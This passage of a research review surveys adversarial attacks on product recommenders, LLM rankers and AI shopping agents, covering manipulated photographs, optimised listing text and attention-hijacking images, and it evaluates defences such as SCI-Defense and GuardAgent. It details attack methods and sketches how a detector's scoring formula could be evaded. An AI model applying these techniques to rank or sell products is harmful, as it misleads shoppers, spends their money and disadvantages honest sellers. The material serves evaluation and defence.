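Liu and Larson tried JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels, separately and at increasing strength. They counted a treatment as sufficient only if it lowered the hit rate to that of the unaltered photographs. In all but one case, neither treatment stopped the insider attack at any strength. The expert attack was easier to stop, but sometimes only at strengths that would also damage unaltered photographs.

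Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, found a much larger effect on a simulated short-video platform. Their processing combined video compression, rescaling, occasional cropping and JPEG compression. They measured an attack's reach, the share of users in a chosen audience who had the video in their top 500. Processing cut the reach of a white-box pixel attack from 91.5% to 0.6%.

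The two results are compatible, because the images were processed differently and a budget of 32/255 leaves a strong signal. Product photographs don't normally go through a video codec, so the steep fall may not occur in a shop. An attacker can also prepare for the processing by testing each change on several randomly processed copies of the image and keeping the changes that work on average.

Wang and colleagues used this averaging in an attack with edits that any creator can make. A program could write a caption on the cover, add a sticker, recolour or crop the cover, and append three hashtags to the title. It tried 120 combinations, then made another 80 attempts to adjust the position, size and colour in the best one. The attacker could query the exact scores of 500 users, which real creators can rarely do.

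With SigLIP, a public encoder for images and text, these edits moved a new video up by 32 percentile points on average among users with unrelated interests. Its reach rose from 1.5% to 15.2% after processing. Captions and hashtags had the largest effects.

The captions and hashtags hardly had to match the target audience. Running the same search with random words in their place still produced a gain of 25.7 points. The edited videos also ranked 25.6 points higher for users outside the target audience. The attack mainly found edits that raised a video's rank for almost everyone, making it much like a universal hub. Edits chosen on a surrogate model, without querying the target model, gained 24 points.

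### Ranking new videos by their content

Wang and colleagues looked for a defence by changing the model's inputs. They separated a video's packaging (its cover and title) from its body (frames from the whole video, with any text blurred out). A model that used only the body placed 17.0% of relevant new videos in users' top 100, compared with 11.3% for a model that used both, but the body-only model was much worse for established videos.

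Their system, Evidence-First Ranking, therefore keeps the existing model for established videos and scores new ones mainly by their bodies. A new video's embedding is

z = ẑ + γ g r, with ‖r‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ g ≤ 1

where ẑ comes from the body and r from the packaging. The gate g lets the packaging count for more when it matches the frames, and γ is a limit that the platform sets. The score is the dot product of z with a user embedding h of length 1, so the packaging contributes γ g (h·r). Neither g nor h·r can exceed 1, so no caption or sticker, however clever, can lift the score more than γ above what the body alone would earn.

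The two models' scores are on different scales, so the system combines their rankings. Each model ranks the whole catalogue, and a video enters the final list at its percentile in the ranking of the model responsible for it. The limit on the score therefore also limits how far new packaging can move a video up the final list.

With γ = 0.02, the same attack gained 5.4 percentile points, compared with 29.2 against a similar undefended model. The guaranteed maximum gain was 7.5 points. The system still placed 17.0% of relevant new videos in the top 100, and the standard measure of ranking quality for established videos fell by about 4%.

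However, Wang and colleagues had fixed γ = 0.1 as their main setting before they saw any results. At that value the attack gained 17.4 points and the guarantee allowed a gain of up to 27.7, so the headline 81% reduction comes from a stricter setting. The defence also worked on a second dataset, but there the body-only model was no longer better than the undefended one at finding relevant new videos.

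The guarantee covers only the packaging. A video gained 3.4 points when an attacker replaced 5% of it with footage from a popular video, and 23.9 points when the attacker replaced half. Wang and colleagues argue that a ranker should respond to such changes because the content is different, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem.

A shop would find the idea harder to apply because the seller supplies every photograph in a kettle's listing, so no part of the listing is hard to fake. The shop could take its own photographs or rely on measurements from its warehouse, but the experiments did not cover product listings.

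### Comparing the results

The ranges below cover all three recommenders that Liu and Larson tested. Each figure is the size of an effect within its own experiment, so the figures cannot be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Dataset | Target model | Budget | Attacker's knowledge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label attack, repeated by Liu and Larson | Amazon men's clothing | AlexRank, VBPR, DVBPR | Not stated | Public encoder, most popular class | Top 5: change of −0.1 to +1.0 points |
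| Insider | Amazon men's clothing | AlexRank, VBPR, DVBPR | 32/255 | Encoder and all user data the model needs | Top 5: below 0.2% to 27–83% |
| Expert | Amazon men's clothing | AlexRank, VBPR, DVBPR | 32/255 | Encoder and a popular item | Top 5: below 0.2% to 0.4–6.5% |
| Semantic | Amazon men's clothing | AlexRank, VBPR, DVBPR | No pixel limit | A popular item | Top 5: below 0.2% to 0.2–1.8% |
| Diffusion with user histories | Amazon men's clothing | VBPR | Penalty for visible change | Histories of 10% of users | Top 5: 2.05% after the attack |
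| Captions, stickers and hashtags | MicroLens-100K videos | SigLIP-based recommender | Allowed edits only | Scores for 500 users, 200 attempts | Top 500: 1.5% to 15.2% |
| The same edits | MicroLens-100K videos | Evidence-First Ranking, γ = 0.02 | Allowed edits only | Scores for 500 users, 200 attempts | Top 500: 3.3% to 5.0% |

A place in the top 500 of nearly 20,000 videos is much easier to reach than a place in the top five of 1,002 products. Results can differ widely even between studies that use the same data and recommender. Liu and Larson's insider attack reached a hit rate of 26.78% on VBPR with the Amazon data, but only 0.12% when Ling and colleagues ran it. Ling and colleagues tested the attack in a black-box setting, without the inside knowledge it depends on, and promoted the ten items with the fewest interactions instead of 1,000 items with none. Their result therefore does not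 contradict the original.

### After the first clicks

All these experiments measure rankings once, soon after the attack, while a seller cares about sales over weeks. As shoppers interact with a new kettle, the next round of training gives it its own β_i and γ_i, so its ranking no longer depends only on the photograph.

In VBPR, this new evidence may favour the attacker. The model trains on sets of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user didn't choose, and learns to score the chosen item higher. The unchosen item can be any item the user never interacted with, whether or not the user saw it. Suppose the altered photograph puts the kettle in front of 2,000 extra shoppers and 20 of them buy it. VBPR learns from the 20 purchases, but treats the 1,980 shoppers who ignored the kettle as if they had never seen it. A shop could count those 1,980 cases against the kettle if it recorded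 every showing, as Kuaishou does.

Training on the altered photograph also adjusts E and θ_u to fit what shoppers did when they saw it, so a perturbation built for the old model may become less effective or more so. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) treats poisoning and evasion with altered images as separate problems.

Liu and Larson suggest that shops stop sellers from changing a photograph once its product has begun to collect interactions. This would protect the rankings of established products from later alterations and keep a seller from swapping an altered photograph for a clean one after making sales. It would also prevent honest sellers from replacing a bad photograph. The rule would not stop an attack that uses the first photograph uploaded, when the recommender depends on the photograph most.

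## How can the wording of a listing change a language model's ranking?

A seller can change a kettle's title and description as easily as its photograph. But replacing a word is a visible change, unlike shifting a pixel's brightness by a few steps, so attacks on text have no perturbation budget in the usual sense. Researchers instead require the new text to read naturally or to stay close to the original in meaning.

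### Text as an embedding and text as part of a prompt

Some recommenders turn each description into an embedding. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, write the score for user u and item i as

s(u, i) = M(e_u, e_i, t_i)

where e_u and e_i are embeddings learned from past interactions, t_i is the embedding of the description, and M is the recommender that combines them. A new description changes only t_i, much as a new photograph changes only one term of the score in VBPR. It can't change the score of any other product.

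An LLM ranker, by contrast, can receive the query and all the candidate listings in one long prompt and write out their order. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt and y is the ranking. All the listings are part of x, so a sentence in the kettle's description can affect how the model treats the other nine products. The seller can criticise rivals by name or write text that looks like the shop's own instructions.

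To attack a text through its embedding, an attacker has to turn the improved embedding back into words. In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) move the embeddings of a document's sentences towards the query and its top-ranked document, convert the results into new sentences and insert these into the document. They tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages, with neural models that score how well a passage matches a query. Almost 96% of the passages originally ranked between 51 and 100 reached the top ten, as did 65% of those ranked between 996 and 1,000. The method doesn't need a surrogate ranker to write the text, but each new passage targets a particular query, and the test did not include product listings.

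### Position, length and claims of superiority

An LLM's ranking can depend on the order of the listings in the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier studies of attacks always put the target listing last. An attack tuned to that order might fail when the target appears elsewhere, so Xing and colleagues shuffled the listings for each run.

Presenting listings in a fixed order also makes results harder to interpret. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) put the target last among about ten candidates. Without an attack, the target reached the top three for only 7.1% of Amazon product queries, compared with 30% expected by chance. The ranker may have given too little weight to the last listing, or the target may have been a poor match, since the search system had also put it last.

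Yu and colleagues tested a detector against CORE, an attack by Jin and colleagues (2026). CORE adds text to a product's listing, asks an LLM to rank the candidates, and revises the text until the product comes first or five rounds have passed. The added text is either step-by-step reasoning that ends by choosing the product or a first-person review that compares it with its rivals. In one case, a car hose moved from tenth place to first after CORE added a review claiming that named competitors leaked, kinked or wore out.

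The test used 480 Amazon queries and 96 web queries, with GPT-4o mini as both attacker and ranker. The target reached the top three for 16.5% of queries without an attack, 47.0% with the added reasoning and 66.7% with the review.

The attacked texts were also much longer than honest ones, with a median of 4,444 characters against 1,240. When Yu and colleagues shortened attacked Amazon listings to the length of honest ones, the share in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. This doesn't show that length itself helps, because the cuts also removed much of the argument. Xing and colleagues tested length separately by adding 30 tokens chosen only to read well. The average rank was 5.81, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected by chance in a list of ten, so extra length alone did not help in that test. However, 30 tokens is far less text than CORE adds.

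The evidence that claims of superiority raise a product's rank is mixed. Yu and colleagues also tested adding short texts that an LLM wrote without feedback from the ranker, using 120 queries for each kind of text. Appeals to expert authority improved the target product's rank for 19.2% of queries, and false claims of popularity did so for 20.8%. A list of every conceivable use for the product, with no claim that it was better than others, improved its rank for 17.5%. Text stuffed with search terms worked most often, at 36.7%. CORE's success may therefore come as much from its repeated revisions as from the persuasive style of its text.

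### Strings chosen token by token

The least natural-looking attacks choose tokens only for their effect on the model. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that replaces tokens in a string a few at a time. The attacker wants the ranking to begin with the target product's name. If the name has m tokens, y₁ to y_m, the error to minimise can be written as

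L_rank = −(1/m) · [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

Suppose the name has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The error is 0.30. If a change to the listing raises the first probability to 0.8, the error falls to 0.14. The first token matters most here because the model usually completes a name it has started, so that token largely decides which product the model names first.

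The gradient shows which replacement tokens are likely to reduce the error. It is only a guide, because a token can't change gradually. The attacker therefore runs the model on a shortlist of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The method requires access to the model's internals or a surrogate model.

The resulting strings often look like gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity:

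perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … ] )

A perplexity of 100 means each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a random choice among 100 tokens. Ordinary product descriptions are more predictable than that, so high perplexity is a warning sign of adversarial text.

### Optimised text that reads naturally

StealthRank, by Tang and colleagues (2025), adds fluency to the attacker's objective. It treats the added text as continuous numbers and improves them with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient and adds a little random noise at each step. The attacker must then convert the numbers into tokens, which can undo the gain. When Xing and colleagues ran StealthRank on a listing for a novel, the listing started at rank 7, reached rank 1 after 299 steps and dropped to rank 9 after 999, even though the error on the continuous version kept decreasing.

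Xing and colleagues avoid this conversion in their own method, Rank Anything First, which writes the text one token at a time. For each position, it uses gradients to pick 512 candidates, then computes two exact errors for each one. L_rank measures the effect on the ranking, and L_read measures how unlikely the token is after the text so far. The method combines them as

L = 40 · L_rank + w · L_read, with w = 2 · (H_max − H) / H_max

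where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, a measure of its uncertainty, and H_max is the highest possible value. After "stainless", for example, the model is almost certain that "steel" comes next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, H_max is about 11.5. If H is 0.5, w is 1.91, so an odd word carries a heavy penalty. Where many words would fit and H is 6, w falls to 0.96, and the attacker has more freedom. The method then draws a token at random, favouring those with low combined errors.

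Xing and colleagues tested all three attacks on listings for books, cameras and coffee machines, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack added 30 tokens. The table gives the range of results across the twelve combinations of product and model. The perplexity figures cover both the original description and the added text.

| Attack | Average rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
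| Kumar and Lakkaraju | 5.6 to 6.9 | 26 to 240 |
| StealthRank | 4.3 to 7.3 | 40 to 96 |
| Rank Anything First | 2.4 to 5.3 | 11 to 29 |

The string attack never beat the chance level of 5.5, which suggests that it depended on the fixed order used in the original tests. But Xing and colleagues tuned and ran the competing attacks themselves. They also assumed the chance level, which is the average rank in a list of ten, rather than measuring it. One of their examples has a product at rank 11, so some lists may have been longer.

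With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack worked better when the text also had to be readable. The average rank was 3.69 when the objective included both the ranking error and the readability error, and 5.01 with the ranking error alone. Xing and colleagues think the readability requirement helps the search converge by keeping the shortlist of candidates from changing too much between steps.

Texts built on Llama for camera listings worked almost as well on the other three open models, with average ranks between 3.32 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, which is worse than chance. This is no evidence that the texts promoted the listings, though Xing and colleagues describe them as partially effective on that model.

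Readable text can still be false. One optimised text described a novel as a Pulitzer Prize winner, and the objective includes no check on such claims. Some attacks on different products produced nearly the same phrases about materials and ease of use, so a shop might find them by searching for repeated wording. In a small comparison, people judged the new texts more natural than StealthRank's, but did not compare them with honest listings.

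### Rewriting the whole description

Instead of adding text, Oh and colleagues rewrite the description of an item so that its embedding earns a higher score. They first train a small language model on product descriptions from the shop, so that it learns how such descriptions usually sound. They then continue training with a second term in the objective:

L = L_text + λ · Σ max( s_max(u) − s(u, i) + 0.01, 0 )

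L_text is the ordinary error in predicting the next word, λ sets the strength of the attack, and the sum runs over sampled users and target items. For each user, s_max(u) is the highest score the recommender gives any item. If s_max(u) is 4.5 and the target scores 4.2, the term is 0.31. It reaches zero when the target scores 4.51, so users who already see the target at the top add nothing to the sum.

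In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate to copy the target recommender's scores. Oh and colleagues tested both versions on Amazon books, with 1% of the items as targets. The table gives the targets' average rank and their share of all top-20 places.

| Recommender | Rank: original | Rank: white-box | Rank: black-box | Top 20: original | Top 20: white-box | Top 20: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
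| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 10.9% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 8.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 9.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |

The dataset has about 10,000 books, so random targets should have an average rank near 5,000 if they competed with every book. The figures fit a list of about 1,100 candidates, including about 100 targets. Reaching the top 20 would be much easier in a list that size than in the full catalogue.

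On AMR, the targets' average rank improved, but their share of top-20 places did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR resisted the attack because its training included perturbed text features, and that FDSA resisted it because FDSA relies more on item IDs than on text.

Learning the style of the shop's descriptions, the first stage of training, was not enough to promote a book. After this stage alone, the average rank on HybridMF was 550.5, slightly worse than the original. When GPT-4 rewrote descriptions without being asked to improve the ranking, the rank got worse on HybridMF but improved on UniSRec.

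Five people then chose the most realistic of three descriptions in 100 comparisons. They picked the optimised text 32 times and text from GPT-2, an older language model, nine times, leaving up to 59 choices for the original. Some rewrites contained invented details. Oh and colleagues consider such errors less important for an attacker, but a buyer could return a product that doesn't match its description.

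### Rewriting a title without knowing the prompt

Some recommenders give an LLM a list of a user's past purchases and ask for the next item. The seller can't see the instructions in the prompt. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to guess them. An LLM proposes several possible instructions, and the attacker keeps those that best reproduce known purchases when given to a surrogate model. The LLM then combines and varies the best ones until the results stop improving.

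The attacker next asks an LLM to rewrite the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the surrogate often recommends. The new title must keep the product's name and stay close to the original in meaning. It must also share enough words with it, measured by

overlap = (distinct words in both titles) / (distinct words in either title)

The required overlap was 0.7 for beauty products and 0.3 for books and games. If no title passes, the method uses the best one it found. Its published example, a new title for an eyebrow pencil, shares 5 of 11 distinct words with the original, an overlap of only 0.45.

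The attack also adds fake accounts, equal to 2% of the real users, and takes effect after the recommender trains on the fake accounts' purchases, so it is partly a poisoning attack. Zhao and colleagues used a surrogate model with 1 billion parameters, a target model with 3 billion parameters, and 20% of the real purchase data. They tried to promote five of the least popular items in each dataset.

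For beauty products, the attack used about 800 fake accounts and raised the hit rate at 10 from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about four to about 16 of 40,226 users. For books, the hit rate at 10 stayed at zero, and the hit rate at 50 rose from zero to 0.0657%. An attack that only inserted punctuation into titles reached the same hit rate at 50 without fake accounts. With so few users affected, these results are weak evidence that careful rewriting works better than random edits.

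### Is a persuasive but truthful rewrite an attack?

The eyebrow pencil's new title added its size and a claim that it was long-wearing. If both details are true, they help a buyer, and many honest sellers would write the same title. Sellers already have a reason to make such changes. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced generative engine optimisation, the practice of rewriting web content so that AI search systems give it more prominence. They reported that adding citations, quotations or statistics made a source up to about 40% more visible in generated answers.

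Yu and colleagues applied nine of these rewriting methods to 480 Amazon listings and measured their effect on an LLM's ranking. Before the test, they classified five methods as manipulation and four as legitimate changes of style. Without rewriting, the target listing ranked in the top three for 7.1% of queries.

| Rewrite | Class | Rank improved | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | Manipulation | 12.7% | 7.5% |
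| Invented sources | Manipulation | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| Added statistics | Manipulation | 14.0% | 7.9% |
| More confident tone | Manipulation | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Keyword stuffing | Manipulation | 13.1% | 7.1% |
| Smoother prose | Style | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Less common words | Style | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Simpler language | Style | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| Technical terms | Style | 15.8% | 7.5% |

The manipulative methods did no better than the legitimate ones. Listings rewritten in simpler language reached the top three most often, but in only about eight more queries than listings that weren't rewritten. A seller who asks an LLM for a single rewrite therefore seems to gain little by making things up. CORE's much larger effect came from repeated feedback from a ranker.

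A truthful rewrite is harder to judge when a seller tests a hundred descriptions of a kettle and keeps the one that ranks highest. The gain is legitimate if that description includes more information about the kettle. If it gives the same facts as the others and ranks higher only because the model scores certain phrases higher, it is an adversarial input. It is still milder than a hidden pixel pattern, because shoppers can read the words and the seller has made no false claims.

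A shop could try to remove the effect of wording by paraphrasing every description neutrally before ranking. Yu and colleagues tested this on 240 CORE attacks, and the share that reached the top three fell from 48.7% to 7.9%. But paraphrasing also pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three. When they applied it to 44 legitimate style rewrites that had reached the top three, 30 dropped out, so an honest seller's rank can evidently depend on wording too.

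### Detecting persuasion

SCI-Defense, the detector by Yu and colleagues, leaves honest listings as they are and moves suspicious ones to the bottom of the results. An LLM judge scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and reasoning that leads the reader to choose the product. Ordinary facts, such as one safety certificate, should score low. The detector combines the scores s₁ to s₅ as

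S = max( w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅, b )

The weights w lie between 0.15 and 0.25. If the highest of the five scores, m, is at least 0.65, then b = 0.5 + 0.6 · (m − 0.65). Otherwise, b = 0. The detector flags a listing when S reaches 0.55.

The review for the car hose scored 0.9 for guided reasoning, 0.8 for attacks on competitors and zero for the rest. Its weighted sum is only 0.34, but b is 0.65, so the detector flags it. In practice, the detector flags a listing when one device scores 0.8 or more, and the shop can tell the seller which one. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

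The detector caught 89.6% of CORE's reasoning attacks and 96.2% of its review attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On Amazon products, it caught 97.5% and 100%, respectively. It caught fewer on web passages (50% and 77%), probably because an argument for an informative page sounds less like a sales pitch. In the comparison of 240 attacks, it pushed 0.6% of honest listings out of the top three, fewer than paraphrasing did.

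Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large catalogue. If one listing in a thousand were manipulated, the detector would flag about 13 honest listings for each manipulated one it caught. In a catalogue the size of Target's, it would flag about 96,000 honest listings. Yu and colleagues recommend having people review the flags and letting sellers appeal.

These figures come from a favourable test. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, and three of the four researchers also helped create CORE. A stronger judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 98.9% of decisions in a smaller test, but it belongs to the same model family. TopCited.ai, which is listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses the detector, but the researchers report no results from live use.

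The judge also doesn't check whether claims are true, so it can flag an accurate but harsh comparison with a competitor and pass an invented statistic. In the test of nine rewriting methods, the detector flagged 69.8% of listings with invented quotations, but only 12.7% with invented sources, 2.7% with added statistics, and 0.8% of those that listed every conceivable use. It flagged 1.7% of listings with legitimate style changes.

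The detector also did poorly on strings that contain no argument. Yu and colleagues ran it on 1,776 texts released with StealthRank, and the judge flagged none of them. The check for unnatural strings caught 22%, using a threshold chosen on different data.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A rule that flagged any text longer than 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the reviews, with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, so SCI-Defense may have been responding mostly to length. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, the length rule did no better than chance at telling the two apart, but the persuasion scores still separated them fairly well.

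The shortened attacks were much weaker, but most of those that succeeded escaped the detector. At the standard threshold, the detector reduced the share reaching the top three only slightly, from 17.5–19% to 15–19%. A stricter threshold of 0.45 worked better against the version that kept the most added text, reducing its share from 17.5% to 5.4%, but it also doubled the false alarm rate on honest texts to 2.5%.

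These attackers did not optimise their text against the judge, but the formula suggests how they could. A text that scores 0.7 on three devices and zero on the others gives b = 0.53 and a weighted sum of at most 0.46, so it passes. An attacker could run a copy of the judge during CORE's revisions and reject any text with a score of 0.8 or more. Yu and colleagues leave a full test of such an attack to future work, so nobody knows how much such a text would still raise a listing's rank.

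### Rules learned from missed attacks

In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) built a detector that revises its own rules. During training, an LLM receives an honest text and a manipulated version of it, and predicts which is which. After every three mistakes, another LLM compares the pairs and rewrites the detection rules. When a new listing arrives, the detector prompts GPT-5 for a decision with reasons, supplying the current rules and three similar examples from its memory.

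Yang and colleagues trained and tested a detector on six kinds of manipulation, including typos, added punctuation, replaced words and complete rewrites by ChatGPT. It detected 88% of manipulated musical instrument titles from Amazon, with a 3% false alarm rate, and 68% of manipulated business names from the review site Yelp, with a 1% false alarm rate. Replaced words were the hardest to detect, since many unusual words are plausible in a name.

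The learned rules clearly improved detection. With fixed initial rules, the same LLM caught 75% on Amazon with an 8% false alarm rate, and 48% on Yelp with no false alarms. A perplexity filter caught only 1% to 2%.

Half of the test texts were manipulated, so the detector's precision was higher in the test than it would be in a shop. If one listing in a thousand were manipulated, the Amazon figures imply that the detector would raise about 34 false alarms for each attack it caught.

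The test texts were new to GuardAgent, but it had been trained on the same kinds of manipulation, so Yang and colleagues also tested it on an unfamiliar attack that plants instructions in the memory of a recommender built on LLM agents. GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false alarms. The published example contains strings of exclamation marks, explicit commands and a demand for the top rank, so it was probably easier to recognise than a fluent rewrite.

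The paper describes the detector as adaptive because it learns from its own mistakes, but the attackers in the tests did not adapt to it. A seller who could submit many titles and see which ones the shop rejected might learn the rules well enough to avoid them. The detector would then have to learn from the new attacks, which it can do only if somebody finds the ones it missed and labels them correctly.

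## How are AI shopping agents steered by what a listing shows?

An LLM ranker orders listings for a shopper to look through, while a shopping agent can choose one product or even pay for it. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) says people can already buy inside an AI chat through ChatGPT, Perplexity and retailers such as Gap and Walmart. Money.ca's *AI shopping agents may be steering Canadians toward higher prices* reports that Visa has built its payment network into ChatGPT so that agents can shop with a user's card details. A shopper can scroll past a poor watch at the top of a search page, but if an agent picks that watch, the user may see only a recommendation with a plausible reason attached, or a charge on their card.

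### What an agent reads

Some shopping agents work from a screenshot. The image encoder processes the whole page, and the model has to read the price and star rating from pixels. Other agents read the page's underlying structure, which holds titles and prices as text, or a data feed with separate fields for each product's price, rating and number of reviews. An agent can also combine these sources.

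What an agent reads affects how easily an altered photograph can mislead it. Qian and Kang tested an attack that makes an agent pick an expensive item when the user asked for the cheapest, using three versions of an agent. In results they call preliminary, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the agent had only a screenshot, 52% when it also had the page structure, and 13% when it had only the page structure. The errors in the last case probably have another cause, because an agent that reads only text never processes the altered pixels. The 52% rate means that the photograph could still mislead an agent that had the price as plain text.

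### A $50 watch disguised as a Rolex

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (May 2026) reported attacks on commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. They used PGD to alter a photograph of the attacker's product until several public CLIP encoders gave it an embedding close to that of a more desirable product's picture. The perturbation budget was 8/255 unless stated otherwise. They relied on the attack transferring to the hidden models, which works because different encoders respond to many of the same visual features.

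The altered photograph contains no instruction, and the model's answer matches the product it perceives. Training the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore hidden commands therefore doesn't help.

The researchers tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. When shown photographs of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, every model recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the photograph of the $50 watch so that the encoders' embeddings of it resembled those of a Rolex Submariner, which sells for about $10,000. After this change, every model recommended the $50 watch.

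They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. They took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch that had been perturbed towards an Apple Watch. When a user asked for a luxury watch, Atlas recommended the candy one, saying it looked "more premium" than the others. This test is closer to real shopping than a choice between two photographs, but the picture never went through Amazon's upload process, which might have weakened the perturbation.

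The same method can make a good product look bad. All six models preferred an Apple Watch Series 11, at $400, to a Samsung Galaxy Watch 8, at $280. After the Apple Watch's photograph was altered by only 4/255 towards a toy candy watch, most of them switched to the Samsung (a caption in the paper says all of them did). Such a small change may have been enough because the attack only had to stop the models from recognising an Apple Watch. In the paper's larger tests on photographs of people, stopping a model from recognising the original was much easier than making it recognise a chosen replacement. A seller can't normally edit a rival's photograph, so this attack suits someone who controls the page, such as the owner of a comparison site.

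The researchers chose these few cases by hand. They don't report how often the shopping attacks worked over repeated trials or across a range of products, so the results show only that such attacks are possible. The comparison of the two cheaper watches also left out most of what a listing contains. An agent that saw a $50 price beside the supposed Rolex might have treated the watch as suspect or as a bargain.

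### Where the disguise fails

Text in the picture makes the attack harder because the models are good at reading it. For photographs of medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255, and even then the model's answer often mentioned the words on the box. So a plain watch face is an easier target than a packet of tea with the brand printed on it.

The agent's answer can also reveal the attack. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of worn-out, unbranded shoes to make a model more likely to identify them as Nike Air Jordans, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Grok recommended them over a new pair and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the photograph. A short answer hides such mistakes, and the request to Atlas limited its answer to left, middle or right, but a seller can't control how a shopper phrases a question.

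Even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP tend to leave faint patterns in the altered photographs that an attentive person can see at high resolution. This protects users only if they open the photograph before the agent buys. The attacker can also test several versions through a model's public interface and upload only the best one, so a method that often fails could still be useful to a seller.

### Drawing attention to one photograph

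Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked a later stage of the model. When a language model writes a word, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next step. The tokens include those that represent the screenshot. Their attack, PRAC, changes a product photograph so that it takes most of the attention the model gives to the page:

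maximise the average of log( Ψ(P) / Ψ(V) )

Here Ψ(V) is the total attention on the screenshot and Ψ(P) is the part that falls on the attacker's photograph. Suppose Ψ(V) is 0.20 and Ψ(P) is 0.04. The ratio Ψ(P)/Ψ(V) is then 0.2, an equal share for one of five products. If the attack raises Ψ(P) to 0.16, the ratio becomes 0.8, leaving the rest for the other four products.

The agent's output would be hard to target directly, because it may be a click at certain coordinates and the seller doesn't know where on the page the photograph will appear. More attention on the photograph is useful wherever it appears. Seip and Hein optimised each photograph over all five positions in a grid and kept changing the rival products, so that the attack would not depend on a particular page.

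They then tested agents built on four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a mock fashion shop with five products per page. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL-A3B and EvoCUA-8B. Each agent opened a blank browser, went to the shop and chose a product. With a budget of 8/255, the agents chose the target product in 83.7% of runs on average, compared with 20.7% when its photograph was unaltered. When "Choose this product" was visibly printed on the photograph instead, they chose it in only 35.5% of runs.

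The attack was weaker on a mock accommodation site with eight listings, each showing a price, a rating and a room type. It raised the average from 11.2% to 50.5%, and individual models ranged from 25.5% (GLM-4.6V) to 89.4% (Qwen3-VL). The extra facts may have given the agents better reasons to choose another listing. But each photograph also filled less of the screen, and the test can't separate the two effects.

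PRAC needs full access to a model, including its attention weights. This is a realistic assumption for some agents, since companies build on open-weight models and train them further. On three of four of these further-trained models, the success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original model's. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to between 35% and 58%, depending on the instructions given to the agent. A photograph optimised on three open models at once did little better than an unaltered one on the closed models Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano.

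Asking the agent to reflect on its choice was an unreliable defence. It reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 66.6% but had almost no effect on GLM-4.6V.

### Two different results for CLIP

Seip and Hein also tested an older attack that, like Zhang and colleagues' attack, uses CLIP to optimise photographs. The agents chose its target in 19.7% of runs, no more often than when the photographs were unaltered. But a CLIP-based disguise fooled all six models in the watch comparison.

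Several differences could explain this. The older attack altered the photograph to bring it closer to a text description of the attacker's goal, while the disguised watch imitated a specific, much more desirable product. The photograph in the mock shop was also a small part of a page, surrounded by competing products from the same clothing category. The mock-shop figure is an average over many runs, while the watches were a hand-picked case. A useful comparison would test the Rolex method in the mock shop on many products, including some with no famous luxury version to imitate.

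### Making the expensive item look cheap

A user's instruction can work against a disguise. Somebody who asks for the cheapest watch isn't looking for a Rolex. Qian and Kang therefore moved photographs of expensive products towards cheap ones. For a single surrogate model, their attack minimises

L_action + λ · [ 1 − cos(e, c) + β · cos(e, e₀) ]

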